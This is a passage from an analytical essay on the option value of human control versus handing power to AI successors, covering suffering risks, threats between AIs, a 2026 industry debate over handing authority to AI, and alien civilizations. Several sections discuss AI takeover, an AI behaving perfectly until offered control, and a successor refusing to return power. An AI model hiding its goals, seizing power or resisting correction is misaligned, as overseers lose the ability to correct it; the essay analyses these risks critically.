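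The reply also shows that an AI's indifference doesn't necessarily invert the option. Suppose a civilization of suffering workers is worth −100 to us and one of unfeeling workers is worth 0. If the AI's first design and the best design it could eventually find each have a 30% chance of suffering, the expected value is −30 whether or not the AI is free to search, so the option has been destroyed but not inverted. It is inverted if the best design is more likely to suffer than the first, for instance if the AI began with unfeeling machines and might discover that pain made them work better.

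Even slight moral concern for digital minds could change the result. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that agents with some of this concern would probably prefer to give good lives to the minds they use as tools, and might also create minds purely to be happy. A successor that cares only about paperclips would do neither.

### Goals that almost match ours

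A successor that shares most of our values could do more harm than one that only maximizes paperclips. The paperclip AI would create minds only when they helped it make paperclips. An AI that aims for a flourishing civilization might fill galaxies with minds, and if it was wrong about what makes their lives good, it would repeat the mistake in every life it created.

Bostrom calls this flawed realization. Sotala and Gloor give an example from Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought the improper dreams it might cause were worse than the pain. An AI that learned its values from historical records might give similar weight to a principle that we would reject after reflection, and impose it on every mind it created.

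A more extreme error would reverse the AI's goal. If an AI contains a complete measure of what humans value and tries to maximize it, a small change could make it *minimize* that measure instead. Sotala and Gloor report that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed never giving an AI a complete description of human values. Reversing its goal would then not direct it towards the futures we would find worst.

The danger arises only if alignment succeeds well enough that the AI wants a universe full of minds, but leaves an error about how those minds should live. The AI must also fail to recognise the error, or not care about it. Sotala and Gloor say only that some errors could have this result, and don't estimate how many would.

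The earlier argument that opposed values are rare offers little reassurance here, because it depends on an agent's values being drawn at random. An AI that has learned our values in detail has most of what it would need to oppose them. A better reply is that sharing most of our values usually helps. An AI that cared about suffering would have a reason to investigate if its supposed utopia went wrong, and if it regarded its own values as open to correction, it could give up a bad principle, as people have done.

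How reassuring this is depends on how bad the failures are. Suppose 95% of near misses produce a future worth 50, and 5% produce a horrible one. The average is positive as long as the horrible future is better than −950. Someone who thinks happiness and suffering count equally may consider a future worse than that unlikely, but someone with a disvalue-focused view may not.

The successor's freedom to act would also have mixed effects. Better medicine would help it protect the minds whose welfare it understood, but it might also use advances in psychology to enforce a cruel principle more thoroughly. Its freedom would have negative option value for us only if the harm outweighed the benefit.

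### Threats between powerful AIs

If several AIs share power, one of them might cause suffering to put pressure on another. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence that creates large numbers of suffering minds, or threatens to, so that an opponent that cares about suffering will give in. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes agential s-risks, in which somebody inflicts suffering on purpose, from incidental ones, in which suffering is a by-product of another goal. Suffering used as leverage is agential, though the AI making the threat may have no interest in suffering for its own sake.

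This kind of extortion requires a victim that shares some of our values. A paperclip AI could threaten to destroy a staple AI's staples, and we would lose nothing if it did. But if one of the AIs were partly aligned, its rivals could threaten things we care about too. The dissenting AI that might bargain for better treatment of other minds would therefore also be a possible target. Sotala and Gloor raise a similar problem with a proposed safeguard, in which developers give an AI the fallback goal of reducing suffering. Other superintelligences could then have a reason to create suffering to control it.

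The AI making the threat must also expect to gain from it. Suppose it gains 100 if its rival concedes, loses 10 by carrying out the threat, and always carries out the threat if the rival refuses. Making the threat benefits it on average if the rival has more than about a 9% chance of giving in. A rival known to refuse nearly every time would be safer, but it might have to suffer some threats being carried out before others believed it would refuse.

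In reply, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that compromise usually benefits everyone, so future agents will probably develop good ways to cooperate. They add that a civilization able to avoid extinction and settle space is likely to be well coordinated. That inference is weaker after a takeover that humans did not survive, but the AIs would still have strong reasons to avoid a destructive war, and they might build an enforcer for their treaties. If the enforcer banned threats, it would protect against the suffering they could cause, even if the AIs cared about suffering only as a bargaining tool.

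The freedom to make threats can clearly make the outcome worse. An AI that is free to change its plans could study a rival's values and threaten whatever would hurt that rival most, which an AI bound to its first plan could not do. But freedom also lets AIs negotiate, and two AIs bound by their original plans to fight might do more damage than two that could make a deal. Whether freedom makes the outcome worse depends on how often AIs carry out their threats and how much fighting their deals prevent.

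### Better knowledge in a harmful project

Learning can also make a harmful project larger. Advances in seafaring made possible the transatlantic slave trade, in which traders forced close to 12 million Africans onto ships. Sotala and Gloor give this example and that of factory farming, which uses modern methods to raise animals cheaply in bad conditions. They cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that the people who developed the technology of factory farming wanted meat and did not want to hurt animals.

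Total harm is output multiplied by the harm per unit. If a discovery lets an AI produce 1,000 times as many paperclips and reduces the suffering per paperclip by 90%, total suffering still rises a hundredfold. So this route to inversion requires output to grow faster than the harm per unit falls, but it doesn't require each method to be crueller than the last.

West's point about efficiency is again the best reply, and it is strongest when a new method removes the suffering completely. Meat grown from cells without a nervous system would do this in farming, however much meat people ate. But West accepted that the desire for efficiency could still lead to great suffering, and an improvement that leaves even a little suffering may not be enough for a civilization that settles space. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them suffered,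 10¹⁶ minds would be suffering around that star, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

Sotala and Gloor think competition and undirected technological development could eventually produce massive suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful about the future, but they expect misaligned AI to decide worse than we could today about whether to colonize space, despite knowing much more. A paperclip AI's suffering workers would be confined to one star unless the AI discovered how to leave the solar system, in which case it would have every reason to take them to other stars.

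## Why human control can lead to succession but not the reverse

A human civilization can hand over to AI in ten years or in ten thousand, but an AI civilization can't hand control back to extinct humans unless it re-creates them first. People who still governed themselves could put off both settling space and choosing a successor until they knew more about what would follow. If a misaligned AI replaced them and its workers suffered, nobody could stop it from taking those workers to other stars.

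### Christiano's reason for preferring aligned AI

In his 2018 essay on good successors, Christiano argued that we should strongly prefer aligned AI even if we knew how to build an unaligned AI that was *probably* a good successor, because aligned AI preserves option value. People with an aligned AI can keep thinking about what kind of world they want before doing anything irreversible, and he saw no sign that we would have satisfactory answers by the time we build advanced AI.

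An aligned AI, in Christiano's sense, tries to do what its operators want, so people who "hand it the keys" have not really given up control. They could have it study consciousness, or design possible successors and predict what each would do. If they concluded that one of these successors should have the universe, they could build it then. Christiano pointed out that both sides of the debate may want a universe full of morally valuable AI in the end. They disagree about whether to hand over control to whatever AI people can build today.

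He did not think the option was worth every sacrifice, and he kept the good successor as his Plan B in case alignment turned out to be very hard.

### A two-stage example

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the option could be worth. Suppose people can build an AI successor today, and it is equally likely to be good, with a future worth 100, or bad, with a future worth 0. A future that humans run permanently is worth 40. Handing over now has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50, so people who had to make a final choice now would hand over.

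If humans can first learn which type of successor they have, they hand over to a good one, which is worth 100, and keep control if it is bad, which is worth 40. Waiting is then worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 40 = 70. This is 20 more than handing over without knowing the type, because humans avoid the bad successor.

But people may not act on what they learn. Suppose they hand over to a good successor only with probability *r*, and otherwise stay in charge. If the successor is good, their future is worth 100*r* + 40(1 − *r*), or 40 + 60*r*. If it is bad, their future is worth 40. The average is 40 + 30*r*, which is more than 50 only when *r* is greater than one third.

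Waiting can also have a cost, and if it costs *c* points, *r* has to exceed (10 + *c*)/30.

| Chance of handing over to a good successor | Value of waiting, before costs | Highest cost worth paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | Not worth waiting |
| 1/3 | 50 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 55 | 5 |
| 2/3 | 60 | 10 |
| 1 | 70 | 20 |

Delaying succession has downsides, but the lost time is probably a small one. *For A Deep Reflection* discusses Toby Ord's idea of a Long Reflection, a period in which humanity would think hard about its values before transforming the universe. Freezing progress for 1,000 years isn't feasible, but once AI can automate thinking, people could do a great deal of reflection much faster. Even a 1,000-year delay would take up only a millionth of a future lasting a billion years.

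People could also make the opposite mistake and hand over to a bad successor. If they do so with probability *s*, the value of waiting falls by 20*s*, to 40 + 30*r* − 20*s*. A test that is right 80% of the time gives *r* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.2, so waiting is worth 60. If a bad successor can imitate a good one perfectly, both probabilities might be 0.8. Waiting is then worth 48, slightly less than handing over at once.

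### A proposal for a deliberate handoff

In June 2026 Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argued that humans should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. (Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought.) He wants the AIs to be ones that think carefully about moral philosophy and change their values as a result. Before people hand over most critical decisions, he would look for:

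- strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, either from consistently good behaviour in important situations where they could misbehave, or from research into their internal workings
- skill at philosophy and a real interest in moral truth, including some moral views that people don't hold
- a willingness to keep revising their values and not lock them in
- stable, consistent preferences, which he says current models lack
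- enough intelligence for the decisions in question
- a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as running a company, and then a period in which humans make the biggest decisions mostly in consultation with AI

In the two-stage example, these conditions are ways of learning the successor's type. Neither Bentham's Bulldog nor Christiano would choose to hand the world to an untested AI today, so the essay is closer to Christiano's position than its title suggests. Bentham's Bulldog writes that giving a misaligned AI control would be extremely bad. He disagrees with people who want humans to stay in charge permanently, with AI as an adviser.

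He argues for handing over control because AIs could be more virtuous and far more intelligent than people, and quick enough to cope with very rapid technological change. He compares three futures. In the best, somebody optimizes the world according to the right values. In a compromise future, the world follows a bargain among reasonable moral views. In an unguided future, which he expects if humans don't hand over control, nobody steers by any particular moral view. He guesses that the compromise future is worth less than a tenth of the best one, and the unguided future less than a tenth of the compromise.

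These guesses would greatly change the example. If a good successor achieves the best future, worth 100, the human-run future is worth at most 1 instead of 40. Waiting is then worth about 1 + 49.5*r*, which beats an immediate handover only if people are about 99% certain to act on what they learn. Someone who thinks human-run futures are nearly worthless therefore risks little by handing over at once, as long as the bad successor is worth 0. If the bad successor is worth −100, an immediate handover is worth 0 on average, and even people who will never hand over do better to wait. The conditions therefore matter most if some successors would be worth far less than 0.

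Meeting all of these conditions might still not produce a good successor. The sequel, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives maybe a 60% chance that the world could, even in principle, build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. It adds that even if AIs didn't find those answers, they would probably get closer to them than humans would.

### How people in charge could waste the option

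Bentham's Bulldog expects humans to refuse to hand control to AI, and to reject its advice, even when accepting would be right. People who decide that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give away most of their money, rarely change what they do. If AI advisers said that the suffering of wild animals was enormously important, he thinks most people would ignore them. He also describes a selection effect in which people correct the moral errors they don't mind correcting, leaving those they are most reluctant to give up.

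If he is right, *r* is lowest when a handoff would do the most good. People's willingness to take an AI's advice about medicine or budgets would be weak evidence that they would let it decide what to do with a galaxy.

A compromise in the essay might make people more willing to accept AI succession. Humans would keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, while AIs decided how to use the rest of the universe. Most people have no plans for distant galaxies, so they would give up little they care about. The arrangement would also leave humans alive and with some power.

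Humans could also lock in their own errors before they learned enough to correct them. Bentham's Bulldog notes that people have kept harmful institutions for very long periods, and asks readers to imagine any past society fixing its values forever. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people freeze their institutions early, and that otherwise they always act on what they learn. If the frozen future is worth 40, waiting is worth 55, which is still better than handing over now. If the frozen future is worth only 10, waiting is worth 40, and handing over now is better.

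Christiano's argument therefore doesn't support every kind of human control. A dictator's perfectly obedient AI is aligned in Christiano's sense, but if the dictator will never reconsider, everyone else has lost the option that was supposed to make alignment valuable.

People might also lose control to a hostile AI while they waited. If a takeover is worth 0, people who would always act on what they learned can accept a risk of up to about 29% and still do better than by handing over immediately. At *r* = ½, they can accept only about 9%. But this risk is a reason to hand over early only if the successor on offer is better than the AIs likely to seize power, since handing over to those same AIs would bring about the outcome people feared.

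A human refusal need not be final, because later generations can decide differently. If each generation has only a 10% chance of accepting a good successor, the chance that at least one accepts is over one third by the fourth generation and 65% by the tenth. *r* can therefore be fairly high in the long run even if everyone alive today would refuse, provided nobody locks in the refusal and little is lost by waiting.

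### Whether AIs could hand power back

Bentham's Bulldog also disputes the asymmetry. He argues that leaving power with humans can be irreversible too, and he doesn't find it obvious that leaving it with humans, who might later pass it to AI, is less risky than giving it to AI, which might later pass it back. He would like an early handoff to be reversible through a legal process, such as a constitutional convention, that lets humans take back control. He adds that today's AI models, when asked, seem to express more concern about lock-in than most people do.

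Suppose that, in the example, people hand over now and a bad successor returns control with probability *b*, early enough for the human-run future still to be worth 40. Handing over now is then worth 50 + 20*b*. If the bad successor always returns control, this equals 70, the same as the value of waiting for people who always act on what they learn, so there would be no asymmetry if a handoff were perfectly reversible.

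But *b* covers only bad successors. If a good AI would obey a constitutional convention, that adds nothing to the value of the arrangement, because nobody needs to remove it. People would need to remove an AI whose goals have turned out badly, but such an AI usually has a reason to stay in power. A legal right to take back control is worth little against an AI that commands every factory and weapon, unless its makers succeeded in making it respect the law even when the law conflicts with its other goals.

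Humans have the corresponding bias against giving up power, as the essay's selection effect suggests. But if they refuse, AI succession remains possible. People can store the designs, or even the trained AI, and return to them a century later. A successor that refuses to step down may also let humans die out, after which *b* is zero unless the successor is willing to re-create them and put them in charge.

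The order of events matters even if people eventually hand everything to one AI. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* considers people who first establish a good process of reflection together and only later choose a single controlling intelligence. They face less downside risk than if good reflection had to begin by accident at the handoff.

### The dispute among AI leaders in November 2026

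In late 2026, the heads of AI companies took up a question that had been discussed on philosophy blogs. On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it.

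Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

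Executives at Anthropic's rivals had been speaking up for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

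Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will". He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He too called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). He distinguished this from letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His view of those was mixed, though *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more autonomy for AI is "clearly desirable in many cases". He accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

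Axios told Castro that it stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that one could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. But someone can want AI to make life-critical decisions and still want people to choose which decisions it makes. A hospital that lets software set drug doses keeps the option of switching it off if patients start dying.

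Amodei, Altman and Wang took similar public positions on governance, but Amodei's stated reason for keeping humans in charge differed from Christiano's. Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he would reject even if it made decisions more efficiently. Christiano's argument no longer applies once people have learned that a successor is good and are ready to choose it, but an argument from self-determination may still apply. In the two-stage example, someone would have to value human self-government at more than 60 points to turn down a successor known to be good.

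Delegating one task at a time could still gradually eliminate the option. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Humans might then hold every office and still be unable to tell a good successor from a bad one. They would be equally likely to accept either, so *r* and *s* would be equal and waiting would be worth 40 + 10*r*, or at most 50. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, a few days after Amodei's reply, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each increase. Such limits could give people time to keep up, if every leading developer observed them.

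Some people in the industry accept a handover without thinking it good. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says there is a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society, which people share because they think the outcome is inevitable (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a big AI lab who did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but saw no other option once superintelligence arrived and thought it much better than everyone dying. That is one person's view, but it shows how a society could hand over control without judging the successor to be good.

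### Why the case for a handoff does not cover a takeover

Bentham's Bulldog's argument depends on his conditions, and nobody applies them in a takeover. Suppose people start with even odds that an AI is good and hand over only if it passes the test that is right 80% of the time. The successor they choose has an 80% chance of being good, so its future is worth 80 on average. A takeover draws from the same pool of AIs but selects them by their willingness to seize power. If 5% of good AIs and 50% of bad ones would seize power, only 1 takeover in 11 brings a good AI to power, and the average future is worth about 9.

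The essay's comparisons also assume a relationship that a takeover ends. It likens a handoff to electing representatives, but voters can dismiss them at the next election. It likens AIs to future generations, who usually grow up among the people they will replace. It also observes that a beginner's veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would only make him play worse. That is true because Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, but the veto might be quite useful if Carlsen had bet on his opponent.

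A takeover by an AI that has excellent values and doesn't trust humans with the future could still turn out well. But from the outside, people could not tell that AI from one that only claimed to have excellent values, and they would lose the chance to find out before the takeover became permanent.

Human consent also doesn't always make a handoff safer than a takeover. An AI that expects people to offer it control has a reason to behave perfectly until they do. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that in 500 years we will either know whether we have solved alignment or be dead, but a patient AI could leave everyone alive while it waited for the offer. Competition could also rush the decision. If a government hands over control without testing the AI because a rival is about to hand over control too, it gets at most the 50 points of an untested successor, and fewer if the AI hid its goals during the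 race.

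## What total extinction leaves open

Total extinction may leave some option value. Comparisons of possible futures usually give it none, and a value of 0 overall, because nobody remains to change course. But another species on Earth could later become intelligent, or a civilization from another star could arrive and use the planets and energy that humans would have used. Either could learn things we never knew and act on them. An AI that replaced us and spread into space could prevent both.

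### Another intelligent species on Earth

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz write that some kinds of life would probably survive human extinction, and that a new technological civilization might evolve in the hundreds of millions of years Earth has left (elsewhere in the article they use 500 million). The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago, when our ancestors were small mammals. If evolution usually took that long to get from small mammals to a technological civilization, it could happen seven more times in 500 million years.

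We can't infer much about how often intelligence evolves from the fact that it evolved on Earth, because anyone who asks must live on a planet where it did, even if that is one planet in a trillion. Other animals provide better evidence. Crows, dolphins and octopuses became good at solving problems independently, so cleverness doesn't seem to require an extremely unlikely event. But in more than 500 million years of animal life, only our lineage has developed advanced technology.

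Suppose the surviving animals need only one lucky step to give rise to a technological civilization, and the step is equally likely to happen in any year. If the average wait is 250 million years, the chance that it happens within 500 million years is 86%. If the average wait is 5 billion years, the chance is about 10%, and if it is 50 billion years, about 1%. What we know about animals is compatible with all three average waits.

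The cause of extinction determines how many steps evolution would have to repeat. A pandemic that killed every human could leave nearly all other animals alive. If a catastrophe left only microbes, evolution would first have to produce complex animals again. If two steps each take 5 billion years on average, the chance of finishing both in time is about 0.5%, a twentieth of the chance with one step. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list some cosmic catastrophes, specific forms of nanotechnology, and misaligned AI as the causes that might leave no life at all.

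Brauner and Grosse-Holz say we can only guess whether a new species would be more or less compassionate or cooperative than we are. A writer on the EA Forum argued that humans value things like fun and learning because these helped our ancestors survive, so other evolved beings may value them too. The argument seems stronger for a species descended from mammals, which already play, feel pain and look after their young.

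We can estimate this with the earlier formula, 0.4ρσ. Suppose a new species has an even chance of appearing, its valuation correlates with ours at ρ = 0.3, and σ is 100. Total extinction would then have a delegated option value of ½ × 0.4 × 0.3 × 100 = 6. That is more than zero but much less than the 40 we would get from an agent that agreed with us perfectly.

### Civilizations from other stars

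The best-known model of how alien civilizations might fill the universe is in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. New grabby civilizations can't arise in space that an existing one controls.

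The model has three parameters: how often grabby civilizations appear, how fast they expand, and how many hard steps lead from dead matter to a grabby civilization. A hard step is one so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. With several hard steps, the chance of success rises steeply with time, so most civilizations should appear late, on planets that last much longer than ours. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that if grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, any civilization that arises on its own has to do so before they get there. In a 2022 review, Dave Moore called this a significant advance on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens.

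The model also implies that grabby civilizations expand very fast, because otherwise we would probably see some of the space they control. If one started a billion light-years away and expanded at half the speed of light, its light would reach us after a billion years and its ships after two billion, so we would have a billion years to notice it. If it expanded at 90% of the speed of light, we would have only about 110 million years.

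This inference assumes that expanding civilizations are visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that they could be hard to see, in which case an empty-looking sky would be weaker evidence that nobody else is coming.

Aliens might also not want to expand. Science Focus' *Why aliens are (probably) too lazy to make first contact* describes Corbet's theory of "radical mundanity", in which the Milky Way may contain a modest number of technological civilizations, none able or willing to spread across it. They might lose interest in looking for others after a few encounters taught them little. If the obstacle is technical, though, it would presumably also hold back an AI from Earth, which would then be no threat to civilizations elsewhere.

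Whether intelligent life exists elsewhere is also unclear. Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024) explains how Kipping and Lewis applied a thought experiment by the physicist E. T. Jaynes to the origin of life. Jaynes imagined adding an unknown chemical to many beakers of water. It would probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in hardly any, because it would dissolve in about half only if conditions were very close to the threshold for dissolving. Similarly, life probably arises on nearly all Earth-like planets or on hardly any.

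A moderate estimate, such as a 50% chance that aliens would eventually use our region, may be an average of two extreme possibilities. A large average number of alien civilizations also doesn't make their arrival likely. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contained a billion civilizations or only ours, the average would be about 500 million, but we would still have an even chance of being alone.

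### How much others would recover

Lukas Finnveden estimated how much of the reachable universe other civilizations would colonize. He used the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, and therefore to a crowded universe. He expected others to have colonized 95% of the reachable universe before anyone from Earth arrived. Of the remaining 5%, others would eventually reach about 70% if we never came, and 30% would stay empty.

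Only that last 5% matters when we compare possible outcomes for humanity, because others get the rest in any case. A similar estimate in Maxime Riché's *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025) puts this share higher, at up to 16%. He estimated that if humanity never settled space, others would take at least 84% of the resources humanity would have used.

Riché says the figure depends on evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for, whereas causal decision theory judges it only by what it causes. If exact copies of us exist elsewhere in a very large universe, our decision is evidence of what they decide, so an evidential decision theorist counts the results of their decisions along with ours.

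A simplified example shows why this could raise the estimate. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be sparse or crowded. If it is sparse, there is one civilization like ours and nobody to take its place. If it is crowded, there are 20 copies of our civilization, and others would recover 90% of each copy's region. If we count only our own region, the average recovery is 45%. If we count every copy's region, the crowded universe has 20 times the weight of the sparse one, and the average rises to about 86%.

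Riché's broader argument in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* combines two hypotheses. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that spacefaring civilizations will claim most resources whether or not humanity creates one. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that ours would produce about as much value as the others, which Riché bases on the Mediocrity Principle, the presumption that we are typical. If both hypotheses are true, human extinction would destroy much less value than it seems to, because other civilizations would use most of the resources we left behind and produce about as much value with them.

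The similarity hypothesis is hard to test without other civilizations to study, and its truth may depend on what we value. In the comments on *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI*, a reader asked whether the argument requires a notion of alignment independent of human values. The reply was that an impartial person who values something only because humans value it should also value what aliens value. Someone who cares about friendship itself, rather than whatever evolved beings want, needn't accept that.

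### How an expanding AI could close both routes

A misaligned AI could unintentionally prevent a new species from emerging on Earth. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that by-products of rapid industrialization might ruin the climate, and that this was much more plausible than the AI building a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds the Sun to collect its light. An AI could also burn plants and animals for energy, although the commenter thought this would speed up its growth only very slightly.

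An AI that spared the animals might still prevent a new option holder from emerging. If an intelligent species evolved from raccoons 50 million years later, the AI would already control the planet, and the species could govern itself only as far as the AI allowed, like human survivors of a takeover.

If a misaligned AI expands into space, aliens who would have settled our region after a pandemic killed us would find it occupied. If stars are easy to defend, whoever arrives first keeps them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a misaligned AI would probably colonize space, and Omohundro's argument that AIs will seek resources applies to an AI with almost any large project.

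Suppose the resources humanity stands to lose are worth 100 if humans or aliens use them, and nothing if they go unused or a misaligned AI takes them. If humanity goes extinct without an AI takeover, aliens would recover 70 by Finnveden's estimate, so 30 is lost. If the AI takes over, all 100 is lost. Preventing the takeover is therefore worth slightly more than three times as much as preventing extinction, as a commenter on the EA Forum pointed out. The ratio is smaller if aliens' use of the resources is worth less than humans' or if the AI's civilization has some value, and larger if that civilization is worse than nothing.

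But aliens face the same danger from their own AI. Suppose every civilization, including ours, has a 50% chance of aligning its AI, and our region is worth 100 to us under an aligned AI and 0 under a misaligned one. Before we know how our AI will turn out, our survival has an expected value of 50. If we die out and Riché's figure is right, other civilizations recover 84% of the region, for an expected value of 42. Preventing extinction therefore gains 8. Stopping a misaligned AI from leaving the solar system gains 42, even if nothing from Earth takes its place, and aligning that AI instead gains 100. This is why Riché suggests putting more effort into ensuring that *if* humanity creates a spacefaring civilization, its AI is aligned.

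Some AI catastrophes would leave the alien route open. In the same EA Forum discussion, another commenter thought many of them would be compatible with alien civilizations, and would not assign more than 90% probability to any particular feature of the world afterward. An AI might fail to expand, or it might meet aliens who were stronger or willing to trade. The argument applies best to a capable AI whose project needs as much matter and energy as it can get.

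Under the earlier formula, succession could leave less option value than total extinction. A new species with an even chance of appearing and a ρ of 0.3 was worth 6. An AI that is certain to be in charge and has a ρ of 0.1 is worth only 4, so if it rules out the new species, delegated option value falls by 2. With a ρ of 0.2, the AI would be worth 8, and succession would leave more option value than total extinction.

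### A misaligned AI compared with an empty region

One respondent to Neyman's question about the worth of a misaligned AI's world thought misaligned AI was probably somewhat worse than having no spacefaring civilization from Earth, because of the potential for aliens. But the respondent also thought misaligned AI was considerably better than nobody ever making heavy use of the resources of distant galaxies.

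Suppose an AI's future is worth *x*, an alien one is worth *y*, and aliens take our place with probability *p*. In the first comparison, the AI is worse than leaving the region to chance if *py* is greater than *x*. In the second, where the region is certain to stay empty, the AI is still better if *x* is above 0.

In another online exchange, one participant guessed that a universe run by aliens would have 50 to 90% of the value of one under human control, and that one run by AIs that had taken over would have 10 to 30%. At the midpoints, 70% and 20%, the AI is worse than an open region if the chance of alien arrival is above 29%. With the figures most favorable to the AI, 50% and 30%, the threshold rises to 60%. Finnveden's and Riché's estimates of how much others would recover are both above 60%.

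The other participant found it bizarre to trust aliens, who have no connection with us, more than AIs trained on human writing. The first replied that a successful takeover is evidence that an AI's values are bad, and that aliens are in roughly our position, so we should be fairly content to swap places with them.

Nate Soares gave off-the-cuff odds, which he stressed were only that, for both cases in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*. For aliens with their own superintelligence, his odds imply about a 46% chance of a future that is at least pretty good and about a 5% chance of a dystopia. For misaligned AI, he put nearly all the probability on mediocre futures, nine-tenths of it on ones without consciousness, and almost none on dystopia. By these odds, aliens are better on average, but someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might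 prefer the AI because it is less likely to produce a dystopia.

Someone who expects misaligned AI to cause great suffering will reject the respondent's second comparison. Another participant in the discussion guessed that a universe under misaligned AI has negative value, partly because they gave some weight to suffering-focused ethics. That participant would prefer the region to stay empty. The respondent expected suffering that arose as a side effect to be much less intense than the best experiences an AI could create on purpose with the same amount of computation.

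About half of the value the respondent saw in misaligned AI came from acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate make deals by predicting each other's actions. The AI might use some of its resources for things a distant civilization values, if that civilization did the same for it. Without that trade, the case for preferring a misaligned AI to an empty region is weaker.

### What a replacement does to the value of extinction

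Brauner and Grosse-Holz set out the effect of replacements in a footnote. They call people who expect human space colonization to be bad on balance future pessimists, and those who expect it to be good future optimists. If nobody would replace us, extinction is worth 0, and preventing it is worth whatever human colonization is worth. Otherwise the calculation has these steps:

1. Let *p* be the chance that a non-human civilization eventually colonizes space if humans die out. It can be lowered to allow for a late start, since a later civilization would reach less of the universe.
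2. Human extinction is then worth *p* times the value of that civilization.
3. Let *V* be the good that human colonization creates and *D* the bad. The replacement's ratio of good to bad is *r* times ours, where *r* is between 0 and 1, because it probably cares less about what we care about.
4. The replacement's good and bad together come to *a* times our total. This is also between 0 and 1, because much of what an alien civilization does might not matter to us either way.
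5. The replacement therefore creates *a*(*V* + *D*)/(*rV*/*D* + 1) of bad, and *rV*/*D* times as much good. Its value is the good minus the bad.

Suppose an optimist expects human colonization to create 75 units of good and 25 of bad, for a net value of 50. Our ratio of good to bad is 3, so if *r* = ½, the replacement's ratio is 1.5. If *a* = 0.7, its good and bad add up to 70, which makes 42 units of good and 28 of bad, for a net value of 14. If *p* = ½, human extinction is worth half of that, or 7. Preventing extinction is then worth 50 − 7 = 43, so the optimist has slightly less reason to prevent it than before.

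A pessimist expects our future to contain 25 of good and 75 of bad, a net value of −50. Our ratio of good to bad is now 1/3, and the replacement's is 1/6. The replacement creates 10 of good and 60 of bad, also a net −50, although its total is 30% smaller than ours. Extinction is worth −25, so preventing it is worth −50 − (−25) = −25. The pessimist still doesn't want to prevent extinction, but preventing it is only half as bad as it would be if extinction were worth 0.

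The table shows what happens when the replacement is worse, with *p* and *a* unchanged.

| Expectation of human colonization | *r* | Replacement's good and bad | Value of extinction | Value of preventing extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimist, 75 good and 25 bad | 1/2 | 42 and 28 | 7 | 43 |
| Optimist | 1/3 | 35 and 35 | 0 | 50 |
| Optimist | 1/4 | 30 and 40 | −5 | 55 |
| Pessimist, 25 good and 75 bad | 1/2 | 10 and 60 | −25 | −25 |
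| Pessimist | 1/3 | 7 and 63 | −28 | −22 |

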